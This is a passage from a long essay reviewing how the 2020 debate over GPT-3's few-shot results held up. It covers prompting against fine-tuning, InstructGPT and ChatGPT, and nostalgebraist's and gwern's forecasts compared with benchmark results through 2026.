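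Researchers outside OpenAI cannot examine GPT-3 in this way because the company never released its parameters. But if it resembled these models, its arithmetic was mostly a specific skill learned from text. The skill involved real calculation, so the sceptics who suspected memorisation were largely wrong about three-digit sums. It was also a collection of separate methods suited to ordinary numbers, and the scores were poor evidence for the general reasoning some commenters saw in them.

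### Unfamiliar rules in 2025 and 2026

gwern had pointed to a more demanding measure of that kind of reasoning. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he complained that standard benchmarks missed what was new about GPT-3, and suggested that a better one might resemble the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet had introduced in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area, or to continue a pattern until it meets an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every square has to be right.

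This test comes closer to made-up arithmetic than a change of base does, because the rule is unfamiliar and has to be inferred from the examples alone. According to ARC Prize, which now runs the test, GPT-3 scored 0%.

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, but the average participant solved only about 60% of them. This supports dxu's point that failing such a test doesn't rule out the ability to reason. The best AI score rose from about 3% in May 2025 to over 90% by July 2026.

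Such a score would have astonished both sides in 2020. Systems built on language models can now infer unfamiliar rules from a handful of examples, an ability that nostalgebraist had thought would be remarkable to find in a language model. He had been talking about a model that had only learned to predict text, however, and that answered at once. The systems that do well on ARC-AGI-2 differ from GPT-3 in several ways:

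- They have had extensive reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check.
- They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it fails.
- The test allows two attempts at each puzzle.
- Developers can train their models on the public ARC puzzles, or on new ones of the same type. The rules in the test are still new, but the kind of puzzle is not.

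Scores on the original ARC suggest that these differences mattered more than size. According to ARC Prize, the best score for a model that answered directly rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length and had trained on part of the public puzzle set, scored 75.7%. Text prediction may well have supplied much of the ability o3 needed, but few-shot prompting alone had brought out very little of it.

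## Whether few-shot prompting was a practical tool

Few-shot prompting might be the most convenient way to use a model even if it brings out only part of the model's ability. In the LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist considered what the method might be good for as models kept growing, but he ruled it out as a tool for people, writing, "I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred." Two weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI launched a product built on prompting.

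### A few days of labelling

nostalgebraist's reasons came from his own work in machine learning. When he spent a few days preparing a labelled dataset for the exact problem he had, the result beat anything he could produce without one. Prompting would save him those days, but he would need time to find a prompt that worked and a way to read the answer out of the model's text. He would usually get worse results, and he would need vastly more computing power. He could see an argument that a model which accepts any task is flexible, but it did not sound promising to him.

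A rough calculation shows what he meant about computing power. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large, so it needs roughly 500 times as much computation per token. If a prompt contains 32 examples, each as long as the question, the model also has to read 33 times as much text. One answer from GPT-3 then takes about 17,000 times as much computation as one from a fine-tuned BERT-Large. A developer who always uses the same examples can process them once and store the result, which avoids most of the extra computation for the examples, but GPT-3 still needs roughly 500 times as much for each remaining token. nostalgebraist acknowledged that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, might reduce the computation needed.

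dxu doubted that past experience says much about how new techniques will perform. nostalgebraist replied that he had cited his only to judge whether GPT-3's abilities sounded useful, not to say what they were. dxu then objected that he kept confusing two questions, how useful a result is now and how much it reveals about larger models. A method with no applications could still be strong evidence about what the next model would do. The distinction is sound, and it applies in both directions, since commercial success would not prove that dxu had read the benchmark curves correctly. On usefulness itself they hardly disagreed. dxu wrote that there were "quite obviously" no practical applications yet.

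### The API of June 2020

On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced an application programming interface (API) that let customers' programs send requests to models from the GPT-3 family, running on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI described a "text in, text out" service for almost any task in English, which a customer could "program" by showing it a few examples. This was the paper's few-shot prompting, now presented as the normal way to use the model. OpenAI added that success depended on how complex the task was.

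According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the test version of the API was free for two months and open only to customers whom OpenAI approved. Companies that had tried it before the launch included Algolia, which makes search software, the study site Quizlet, and Reddit. When OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, it called the API its first commercial product and reported tens of thousands of applications for access. That number reflects interest in the API more than satisfaction with it, though few people had shown interest in the paper.

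OpenAI said it offered an API instead of releasing the parameters partly because such large models were expensive to run, so only larger companies could have used them. So nostalgebraist was right about the cost. But API customers did not need the hardware or the expertise, and someone making a few hundred requests a day has little reason to care how much computation each one takes.

The announcement, which OpenAI updated in September, also offers customers the chance to train a model on their own examples. gwern wrote that the API did not support this in mid-June, although OpenAI was working on it. Most early users therefore could not fine-tune GPT-3, and had to choose between prompting it and fine-tuning a much smaller model.

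### Poems, parodies and web pages

gwern was in a good position to compare those two options, because he had already fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on poetry. He got access to the API in June 2020 and used it for poems, puns, dialogues and literary parodies. As a rough measure of quality, he counted how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing to other people. With the smallest GPT-2 it had been a few hundred, and with the largest it was 50 to 100. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, it was about five, and sometimes only three.

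Gwern thought the poems from a prompted GPT-3 were clearly better than those from a fine-tuned model. But he knew which model had written each poem, and his comparison does not separate the effect of prompting from the effect of size, because GPT-3 was 116 times larger. He had no doubt that fine-tuning GPT-3 would improve its poems further, but he didn't think he needed to.

In gwern's experience, fine-tuning had given GPT-2 knowledge it lacked and kept it on task. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 might write a few lines of a poem and then start a news article about Donald Trump. GPT-3 had far more knowledge and strayed from the task much less. He had assumed he would have to train GPT-3 on his essays before it could imitate him, but a line announcing a new essay by Gwern Branwen was enough.

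Other users tried tasks for which hardly anyone would have had a dataset. Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to write working code for parts of web pages from descriptions such as "5 buttons, each with a random color and number between 1–10". Andrew Mayne had it rewrite difficult texts for schoolchildren and retell films in emoji. *Generation Text*, a report on the early testers in an AI newsletter, lists business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code. People shared the attempts that had worked, so these demonstrations are little evidence of how often the model failed. They do show a use that nostalgebraist's comparison had left out, namely one-off tasks such as writing a single memo, for which nobody would spend days labelling examples.

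Still, he was right that prompting takes time. gwern called it "prompt programming" and gave many examples of it going wrong. A request to summarise *Harry Potter* in the style of Ernest Hemingway could produce a dozen rude reviews of twentieth-century literature. gwern had to write the first two or three sentences of his parodies himself before GPT-3 would continue in the right style. When he tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a count is odd or even), it stayed at almost exactly 50:50 between the two answers however many examples he added.

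gwern argued that a failed prompt proves little, since what matters is whether any prompt works. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what a model is capable of. It is much too generous for a tool, because a user needs to find the working prompt at a reasonable cost and may not know whether there is one.

Fine-tuning on poor data could also make the model worse. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game in which the model continues the player's story, had fine-tuned GPT-3 on adventure stories, and gwern thought this had seriously damaged the model because the stories were badly written and often violent. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used the game to look for questions that GPT-3 could not answer. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the questions the game had got wrong directly to GPT-3, it solved half of them, though some of the difference may come from other changes that the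 game made to prompts and settings.

### "Blindsided"

Reviewing his post later, nostalgebraist wrote that the API's release had "blindsided" him. He had thought it obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and had taken the paper's results as a way to explore the model's properties. He had not understood that OpenAI "really meant it" and believed in a future where people would work with language models entirely through prompts in ordinary language.

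He had made the same mistake a year earlier. In the original post he called GPT-2's zero-shot tricks, such as its "tl;dr" summaries, "weird and goofy" and not how anyone would want to do these tasks. When he reread the GPT-2 paper for his review, he saw that it too had presented them seriously.

This explains part of his disappointment. The few-shot scores were mediocre as benchmark results, but they were also a first trial of an interface that would need no training data. For that purpose, they only had to be good enough for people to start using it, and matching BERT's score without a training set was a fairly promising start.

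### InstructGPT

Prompting GPT-3 was awkward because the model had learned to continue text, and a continuation is not always an answer. gwern, who has revised his page since 2020, suggests a remedy there. Researchers cannot tailor prompts to scores of tasks one at a time, so they could fine-tune the model on all the tasks together, which should work at least as well and take much less effort. Instruction tuning does roughly this. Google's FLAN had applied it to standard research tasks in 2021, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to requests from users of OpenAI's API. They worked in three steps:

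1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same request, for 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 so that its answers would score well with the reward model. This took another 31,000 prompts and no further labels.

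Ouyang and colleagues called the results InstructGPT and tested them on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time. Examples in the prompt seem to have helped, but much less than training did.

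The judges came from the same team whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, so they were likely to favour it. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with contractors who had produced no training data and got about the same result. Although the judges preferred InstructGPT, it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, until the researchers mixed some ordinary text prediction back into the training. It also still invented facts, though on tasks that required it to use only the supplied text, it did so about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

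The contractors also sorted the requests by type, which helps explain why benchmark scores had been a poor guide to demand. Writing new text accounted for 45.6% of the requests, open questions for 12.4%, brainstorming for 11.2% and chat for 8.4%. Classification, answering questions about a given text and extracting information, the tasks most like those in SuperGLUE, together made up only 8.0%. The sample leaves out companies that had built GPT-3 into their products, where such tasks may have been more common. Even so, nostalgebraist's advice to prepare a labelled dataset suits only a small share of these requests.

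The content of the training data also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN's tasks and one on the similar collection behind T0, and compared every model with the same baseline, the version of GPT-3 that had been through only the first step. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4% of the time, but they preferred the FLAN copy only 29.8% of the time and the T0 copy 26.8%. Training on research tasks phrased as instructions had not taught the model to give these users what they wanted.

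When the InstructGPT project began, few people were sending the original GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because they had learned that instructions did not work well. The contractors therefore had to write the first ones themselves. With InstructGPT, users no longer had to phrase a request as the beginning of a document.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI brought this approach to the general public in November 2022 with ChatGPT, which it trained much like InstructGPT, but for conversation. ChatGPT quickly drew many millions of users.

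In a conversation, the model receives the earlier messages along with the new one, so a user who dislikes an answer can say what is wrong with it. Users of the 2020 API had to foresee misunderstandings and choose examples that would prevent them. ChatGPT still depends on in-context learning, but most of what it learns this way comes from requests, corrections and pasted documents, and few users write out solved examples first.

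### Examples for reasoning models

Examples seemed both unnecessary and harmful for models that reason at length before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They listed as a limitation that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and advised users to describe the problem, specify the format of the answer and leave out examples.

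DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting made R1 perform worse, but gave no figures and did not say which tasks it had in mind. Its own table of results includes a score on DROP with three examples in the prompt. One plausible explanation is that typical examples go straight from question to answer, while R1 had learned to work through a problem first.

Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, found a case where examples helped. They asked models to sort 551 Amazon reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The table gives the percentage each model got right. The 32-billion-parameter model is a smaller one that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

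| Examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | Distilled R1, 32 billion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| 10 | 79.7 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| 30 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| 40 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 86.6 |
| 50 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 81.7 |

R1 did better with any number of examples than with none. Its gain of 14.5 points from 30 examples is nearly seven standard errors, and its loss of 8.7 points between 30 and 50 is more than four, so the choice of reviews explains neither. But Huang and Wang used only one set of examples for each prompt length, and the models' answers were partly random, so the exact peak at 30 may not mean much.

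Whoever labelled the reviews chose where "positive" ends and "strongly positive" begins, so a model can learn the boundary from examples but not by reasoning. A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so an example adds little and may distract. If this explains the difference, the DeepSeek team's advice is good for problems that can be fully described but poor for tasks that depend on someone's particular habits.

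OpenAI's advice is close to that. Its guide for its reasoning models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, tells developers to try a prompt without examples first and add some if needed. A more general OpenAI help page recommends the same order and puts fine-tuning last, for cases where neither kind of prompt has worked, whereas nostalgebraist in 2020 would have begun with fine-tuning. The page also recommends showing the model the desired format of an answer, which is again a matter of convention.

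### The end of a fine-tuning service

OpenAI is now withdrawing fine-tuning for most customers. As recently as 2025, in a report for businesses quoted on the software company Tessl's blog, it compared an ordinary GPT model to a suit from a shop and called fine-tuning "the tailored option". According to the August 2026 version of its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027 and use the resulting models until OpenAI retires the base models.

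Tessl's explanation is that the best general models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. That is probably part of the reason, but OpenAI may have had others. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer suspected that the company wanted to save money. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), someone guessed that it was short of processors. A user there also pointed out that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were no longer OpenAI's best models. Low demand for fine-tuning those models would not prove that customers had no use for fine-tuning newer ones. Anyone with the hardware can also still fine-tune models whose parameters are public.

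The same page gives a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for davinci-002 and babbage-002, which OpenAI had introduced in 2023 to replace the original GPT-3 models. These two replacements had no instruction tuning, so people had to prompt them much as gwern had prompted GPT-3. OpenAI suggests replacing them with small versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which follow instructions.

### Who preferred what

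nostalgebraist's forecast did best for the kind of work he knew. A company that sorts the same sort of document a million times a month can recover the cost of a labelled dataset, and a small fine-tuned model may still be cheaper and more accurate for it, as ServiceNow's researchers found with workflows in 2025. "Always" was too strong even there, because a general model is now often good enough that the dataset is not worth the trouble.

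The forecast was wrong for nearly everyone else. It assumed a user with one well-defined problem and several days to spend on it, but most people had many small problems and wanted answers immediately. They chose to write plain requests rather than train their own models, and probably would have done so even if training had given somewhat better answers.

However, the models they chose had been heavily fine-tuned. InstructGPT required tens of thousands of prompts and a team of contractors. This was the labelling work that nostalgebraist had recommended, but OpenAI did it once for all its customers. In 2020 gwern wondered whether anyone would still need fine-tuning, and it turned out that the companies serving individual users did, though the users themselves did not. Prompting with solved examples became a technique for special cases. It was most necessary in the short period when models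 could do many tasks but could not yet reliably follow a request.

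## The 2021 restatement and the later self-assessments

A year after his post on the GPT-3 paper, nostalgebraist made a broader claim in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), about what would happen as developers kept making these models bigger. He wrote the essay in July 2021, never finished it, and posted it on LessWrong that November with a warning that he no longer agreed with all of it. Some sections contain only notes on what he had meant to argue.

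On LessWrong, he saw people seriously worrying that the first superhuman AI would be a GPT-style model, and he thought they overrated the models. Elsewhere, he saw people unimpressed by a simple recipe that kept improving the models with "eerie, physics-like regularity", and he thought they were hardly paying attention.

### The enthusiast's argument

nostalgebraist first set out the case for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, from larger language models. He credited gwern, among others, with much the same argument. It has four premises:

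1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. This takes no new ideas, so someone will do it.
2. Loss could well keep falling until only the true unpredictability of text is left. It might also stop earlier, at patterns too hard for the models to learn, but there was little evidence either way.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict an advanced mathematics textbook as well as possible, for instance, it would have to be able to write one.
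4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepted the first three premises and rejected the fourth, conceding more than readers of his 2020 post might have expected. The first three leave open how much compute a noticeably smarter model would take. The trend in loss is important if the answer is ten times as much, but has no practical consequences if it is 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. Most of the abilities that people mean by AGI might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small to detect with an ordinary test set.

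According to nostalgebraist, enthusiasts believed the fourth premise because GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. gwern had found the theoretical argument unconvincing until GPT-3 seemed to support it. The case therefore depended heavily on one comparison, which nostalgebraist did not think anyone had made properly.

### Food at the end of the maze

nostalgebraist thought that prompting a language model lacked any equivalent of the food an experimenter puts at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it. The model is trained to continue text by people who are often ignorant, careless or joking, so predicting the text correctly may mean giving a wrong answer. He wrote that much of the model's task is to work out which abilities it should not show at a given moment.

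He used "ecological evaluation" for tests in which the system's own training objective rewards the ability being tested, which gives the system a direct signal of what the tester wants. He did not mean tests that resemble everyday use, as the term may suggest. One way to reward the ability is to fine-tune a model on the task. Another is to build a language model into a reinforcement learning agent, so that training will draw on any ability that helps the agent earn rewards.

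nostalgebraist doubted that it made much difference whether fine-tuning added the ability or revealed it. Researchers had matched the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a network's bias terms, a small group of its parameters. He thought of these adjustments as strengthening or weakening patterns the model could already recognise.

He thought few-shot prompting gave a distorted picture of how much models improve with size. A model may fail because it has not recognised the task, which makes it look less able than it is. Larger models are better at both recognising and doing tasks, but people tend to credit the whole improvement to ability. The wording of the prompt adds noise, and when someone searches for better wording, the test measures the person and the model together. Testers may also search harder for good wording when the model is large.

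His main example came from janus, a pseudonymous writer who had studied French translation with GPT-3. When the model did badly without examples, it had often produced an empty line or more French instead of a translation. A few complete failures among good translations can give the same average score as translations that are all mediocre. janus also compared ordinary prompts with a control prompt that gave no information about the task, and found that in larger models, more of the few-shot score came from the plain request and less from the examples.

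nostalgebraist thought this made it odd to advertise that larger models gain more from examples. He compared it to praising a friend's sharp hearing by saying that if she misses something the first time, she always catches it when you repeat it.

In July he wrote that "no one knows" how capable GPT-3 was. By November he had withdrawn the remark after reading the P-tuning paper, which gave GPT-style models the kind of test he wanted. He still knew of no results from such a test for a model as large as GPT-3.

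### What he expected from larger models

Part of nostalgebraist's argument was based on how loss is calculated. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by 0.69 nats, the same as if the probability had gone from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for fixing its worst weaknesses before perfecting its strengths. He concluded that even small models become passable at almost everything, and that larger ones improve slowly at everything at once.

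The only sudden improvement he knew of was in arithmetic. In November he added that he had overlooked BIG-bench, whose organisers had shown early results in May 2021. Performance on two of their four example tasks improved smoothly, but on the other two it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

He also tested a claim by OpenAI researchers that models with 100 million parameters think every president is George Washington, while models with 3 billion understand the order of the presidents. He gave several models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the probabilities they assigned to each next name. The small versions of GPT-2 often ranked the right name in their top ten even when they did not rank it first, so a count of right answers would miss their partial knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar point about emergent abilities two years later.

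The rest of his evidence was personal. His Tumblr bot, which had made over 80,000 posts, had moved from a model with 774 million parameters to 1.5, 2.7 and then 6.1 billion. He could barely notice each increase. Larger models made sense for longer, but their failures were just as bad. In one GPT-3 text about a Harry Potter film, a character killed Dumbledore, who later turned up in the hospital wing, and the plot summary then became a cheerful film review.

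This is honest evidence from someone who had read tens of thousands of samples, but casual text seldom requires difficult reasoning, so it is a poor test of whether such reasoning has improved.

His forecasts were:

- Larger models would probably automate all the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3.
- People would make wonderful new things with them, and the models would be "highly impactful, but banal".
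- They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, or really in any way that GPT-2 was not.
- They would more readily write text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at this compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.
- They might one day form part of an AGI.
- GPT-4 would still kill and revive Dumbledore, a little less often.

### Replies to the 2021 post

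janus, who called it the best post about language models in a long time, sided with the enthusiasts and agreed that the fourth premise was the crux. A model might improve gradually at single steps, janus argued, but many tasks require a long series of steps that all have to be right. The second column below follows janus's example of a task with 100 steps. The third shows how many steps a model could take before its chance of success fell to one half.

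| Chance that each step is acceptable | Chance of 100 acceptable steps | Steps at an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A model could therefore go from useless to reliable at a long task without any sudden change inside it. nostalgebraist, who had not thought of this argument, pointed out that ordinary writing also takes many steps yet improves smoothly. A slightly odd word rarely ruins a text, and even small models choose acceptable words nearly every time. The argument applies when a single mistake ruins the result and the success rate is passing through the range in the table. He thought this might explain the sudden rise in arithmetic scores, since a network may have to calculate in several stages, one layer after another.

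janus also asked why little should come of the models' abstract reasoning. GPT-3 could sometimes reproduce a chain of thought about an unprecedented situation just as janus had worked it out. If that was abstract reasoning in a person, what was it in GPT-3?

nostalgebraist answered by describing his own thinking. A "babbler" in his mind produces sentences that sound like him, and a "critic" then checks whether they make sense and rejects most of them. GPT resembled the babbler. It could not take back what it had written, so by the time a bad argument was recognisable, it was already in the text. He suspected that reasoning would work better with a language model inside a larger system that supplied the critic.

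He also thought much of the apparent reasoning was a compressed form of memory. He guessed that when GPT-3 sorted a short list of numbers, it was doing something like averaging over the programming tutorials it had seen, and had not learned that a list can have any length. He thought a large enough model would eventually have to learn the real method or stop improving. But he expected memorisation to keep lowering loss for a long time before then, and he called all of this speculative.

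janus replied that people can reason out loud without planning ahead or going back, and that GPT-3's best passages looked like the same thing. In any case, janus saw GPT as a seed around which people would build AGI, so its faults did not all need fixing inside the model. On this point they were closer than their forecasts suggest.

Other commenters questioned the call for ecological tests. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked why reinforcement learning should be able to bring out every ability a model has. nostalgebraist agreed that it gives only a lower bound on ability, just as a student who knows the material can still do badly on an exam. But nostalgebraist argued that reinforcement learning pushes a model to use its useful abilities, because leaving them unused means missing rewards, while prompting creates no such pressure.

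Another commenter defended few-shot prompts because they take no special cleverness to write, which makes it easier to compare different tasks. A carefully engineered prompt may contain part of the solution. A prompt that made GPT-3 prove a famous conjecture would be worthless if it already contained the proof. This is a good reason to keep few-shot tests for comparisons, though it does not make them a good measure of the most a model can do.

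### A disappointing paper about an interesting model

During LessWrong's review of 2020 posts in the winter of 2021–22, nostalgebraist assessed his own and thought it held up well. He still believed that the label "meta-learning" had misled people and that the paper had done little to extend what language models could do. He wrote that GPT-3 was probably capable of new things, but that most of the paper reproduced BERT's results.

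He withdrew several other points:

- He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name GPT-3. He had once made a similar complaint about the name GPT-2 and had forgotten it.
- He had called this about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020, which he now said was wrong "even as hyperbole". GPT-3 was a far bigger step up in size than earlier models, and it was worth knowing what happened at that size even if the answer was nothing especially new.
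- He had been too sure that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, and had assumed that everyone agreed. He still believed it, but could see that it was disputed.

He had also failed to foresee the API. In the second and third withdrawals, he concedes much of Kokotajlo's argument in the original thread that testing a familiar prediction at a new scale has value of its own.

One reader thought the 2020 and 2021 posts made quite different claims, since the first was about the paper and the second about the model. nostalgebraist replied that both started from the same premise, that the few-shot results were "philosophically confusing and numerically unimpressive". From this he concluded in 2020 that the paper was disappointing, and in 2021 that nobody understood GPT-3's abilities well and that researchers needed better tests.

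He explained the difference between the paper and the model with a comparison he repeated in 2021. Suppose researchers found a superintelligent alien and reported only that it scores about 100 on an IQ test while blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess. Their report would be disappointing even though the alien was not.

His response to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis makes it harder still to take him for a sceptic. In 2020 the two critics published a list of GPT-3's failures, together with the 157 questions they had tried. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they had first tried their questions on the game AI Dungeon and discarded those it answered well, without recording how many there were. nostalgebraist noted that there might have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. (Marcus and Davis themselves acknowledged that their totals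 were essentially meaningless.)

He also disputed how the critics marked GPT-3's answers. In one story, a restaurant customer was trying to drink soup with eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the customer borrow a neighbour's spoon, and the critics marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. nostalgebraist replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and that GPT-3 had continued a strange story in a strange way, as a text predictor should. He held OpenAI and its critics to the same standard and thought neither had tested the model well.

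### gwern's second anniversary

gwern reviewed his own position in May 2022, in a Reddit post that he later republished as *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). He thought events had gone his way. Researchers had moved from mocking GPT-3 to calling its success obvious, and several laboratories had built similar models. In his view the curves had not bent, and "it is still May 2020". That change in attitudes has lasted. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes people now treating it as almost trivial that a bigger model with more training compute gets better.

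gwern's account of the first reactions is less reliable. He writes that the paper appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" was "the consensus". It was not the consensus on LessWrong, where the post drew many downvotes and an early leading comment disagreed with it. gwern was one of the dissenters himself. The comment that likened nostalgebraist to a hostile referee seems to be his, judging by dxu's answer to a follow-up question about it, which begins by declining to speak for gwern.

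He may have been thinking of researchers in general, and he links to a discussion with the same title on Reddit's machine learning forum. Disappointment was probably common there, and the slow response of rival laboratories fits that. But the paper won a best paper award about half a year later, so any consensus among researchers did not last long. nostalgebraist had made the opposite mistake when he assumed that everyone thought large transformers were like small ones.

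*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* also includes forecasts for the following two years, and gwern has since added comments in brackets. A Reddit user posted an outside evaluation on 4 October 2024, which gwern links at the top of the page. The table lists some of the forecasts and what happened.

| Forecast of May 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give power users direct access to their models | OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals followed |
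| PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model that uses all its parameters for every token | Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 had 405 billion; several leading companies stopped publishing sizes |
| Written-out reasoning, and training on a model's own best answers, would bring more large gains | OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 |
| Video generation would be the next field to fall | OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 |
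| Self-driving cars would make no major progress | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 |
| There might be a sudden advance in mathematics | In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad |

gwern calls the first of these "the most important wrong prediction". He does not feel bad about it because, he says, nobody inside or outside OpenAI expected a somewhat better InstructGPT with a convenient website to become so popular. That excuses him for missing the date. But his forecast assumed that fear of embarrassment would outweigh competition, and he had himself expected start-ups to produce the most striking applications. It would have taken only one of them to put pressure on the large companies.

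His forecasts about methods were more accurate than his forecasts about companies. He had suggested letting a model write its own difficult questions, answer them many times and train on the most common answers. In a bracketed note from 2025, he writes that such techniques are still producing gains. He developed the idea in a LessWrong comment in January 2025, where he argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. Once o1 has found a solution after many wrong turns, developers can cut the wrong turns and teach the next model the direct route.

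nostalgebraist's best-known essay of that year, "the void" (June 2025), is about the assistant character that companies train their models to play. It extends his remark of 2021 that a language model is always playing the part of some writer, but it is not about how much smarter larger models become.

### The 2021 forecasts against the evidence of 2026

The forecast of little progress in abstract reasoning has proved wrong most clearly in mathematics. GPT-3 got about a fifth of simple three-number calculations right. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

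The same month, the research institute Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which the best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch corrected the problem set between the two results, so they are not exactly comparable, and the current version has only 43 problems. But a model that only produced text that sounds like reasoning would not get the right answers to problems this hard.

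Programming contests provide similar evidence. Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad on the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university competition. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, while the best human team solved 11. The system used general-purpose models that were not specially trained for the contest. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. This arrangement looks a lot like nostalgebraist's babbler and critic, except that the critic was also a language model.

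Contest problems are short, and GPT-3's descendants might still have lost coherence on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person needs to do them. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

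This is close to what janus's argument predicts. If every step carries the same small risk of a mistake that ruins the task, cutting that risk tenfold lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. In "Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?" (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted METR's earlier data fairly well. nostalgebraist had correctly described the same pattern when he wrote that larger models go longer before they fail. But he was wrong to think it banal, because a model that goes long enough without failing can finish a day's work.

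METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check, and a 50% success rate is far too low for many purposes. So the measurements do not refute his claim that failures remain strange when they occur, but they show that failures can become rare enough for the models to do useful work anyway.

In his defence, nostalgebraist was forecasting what larger language models would do, and the systems of 2026 also depend on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools such as code interpreters. By the end of 2024, increasing size alone had started to produce smaller gains. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who granted that larger models were improving less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had, but thought that progress continued, and perhaps sped up, because of techniques like those behind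 OpenAI's o3. The muted reception of GPT-4.5 a few months later fits his description.

Long reasoning also supplies what nostalgebraist said was missing. A model still cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try another. He saw the problem clearly in 2021 but did not expect that a transformer could learn to criticize its own output, doing much of the checking in the text it writes.

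Reinforcement learning also provides a reward, like the food at the end of the maze. Developers have now done roughly what he asked for with very large models, and found far more ability than few-shot prompts had shown. This supports his complaint about prompting but counts against his belief that there was little new to find.

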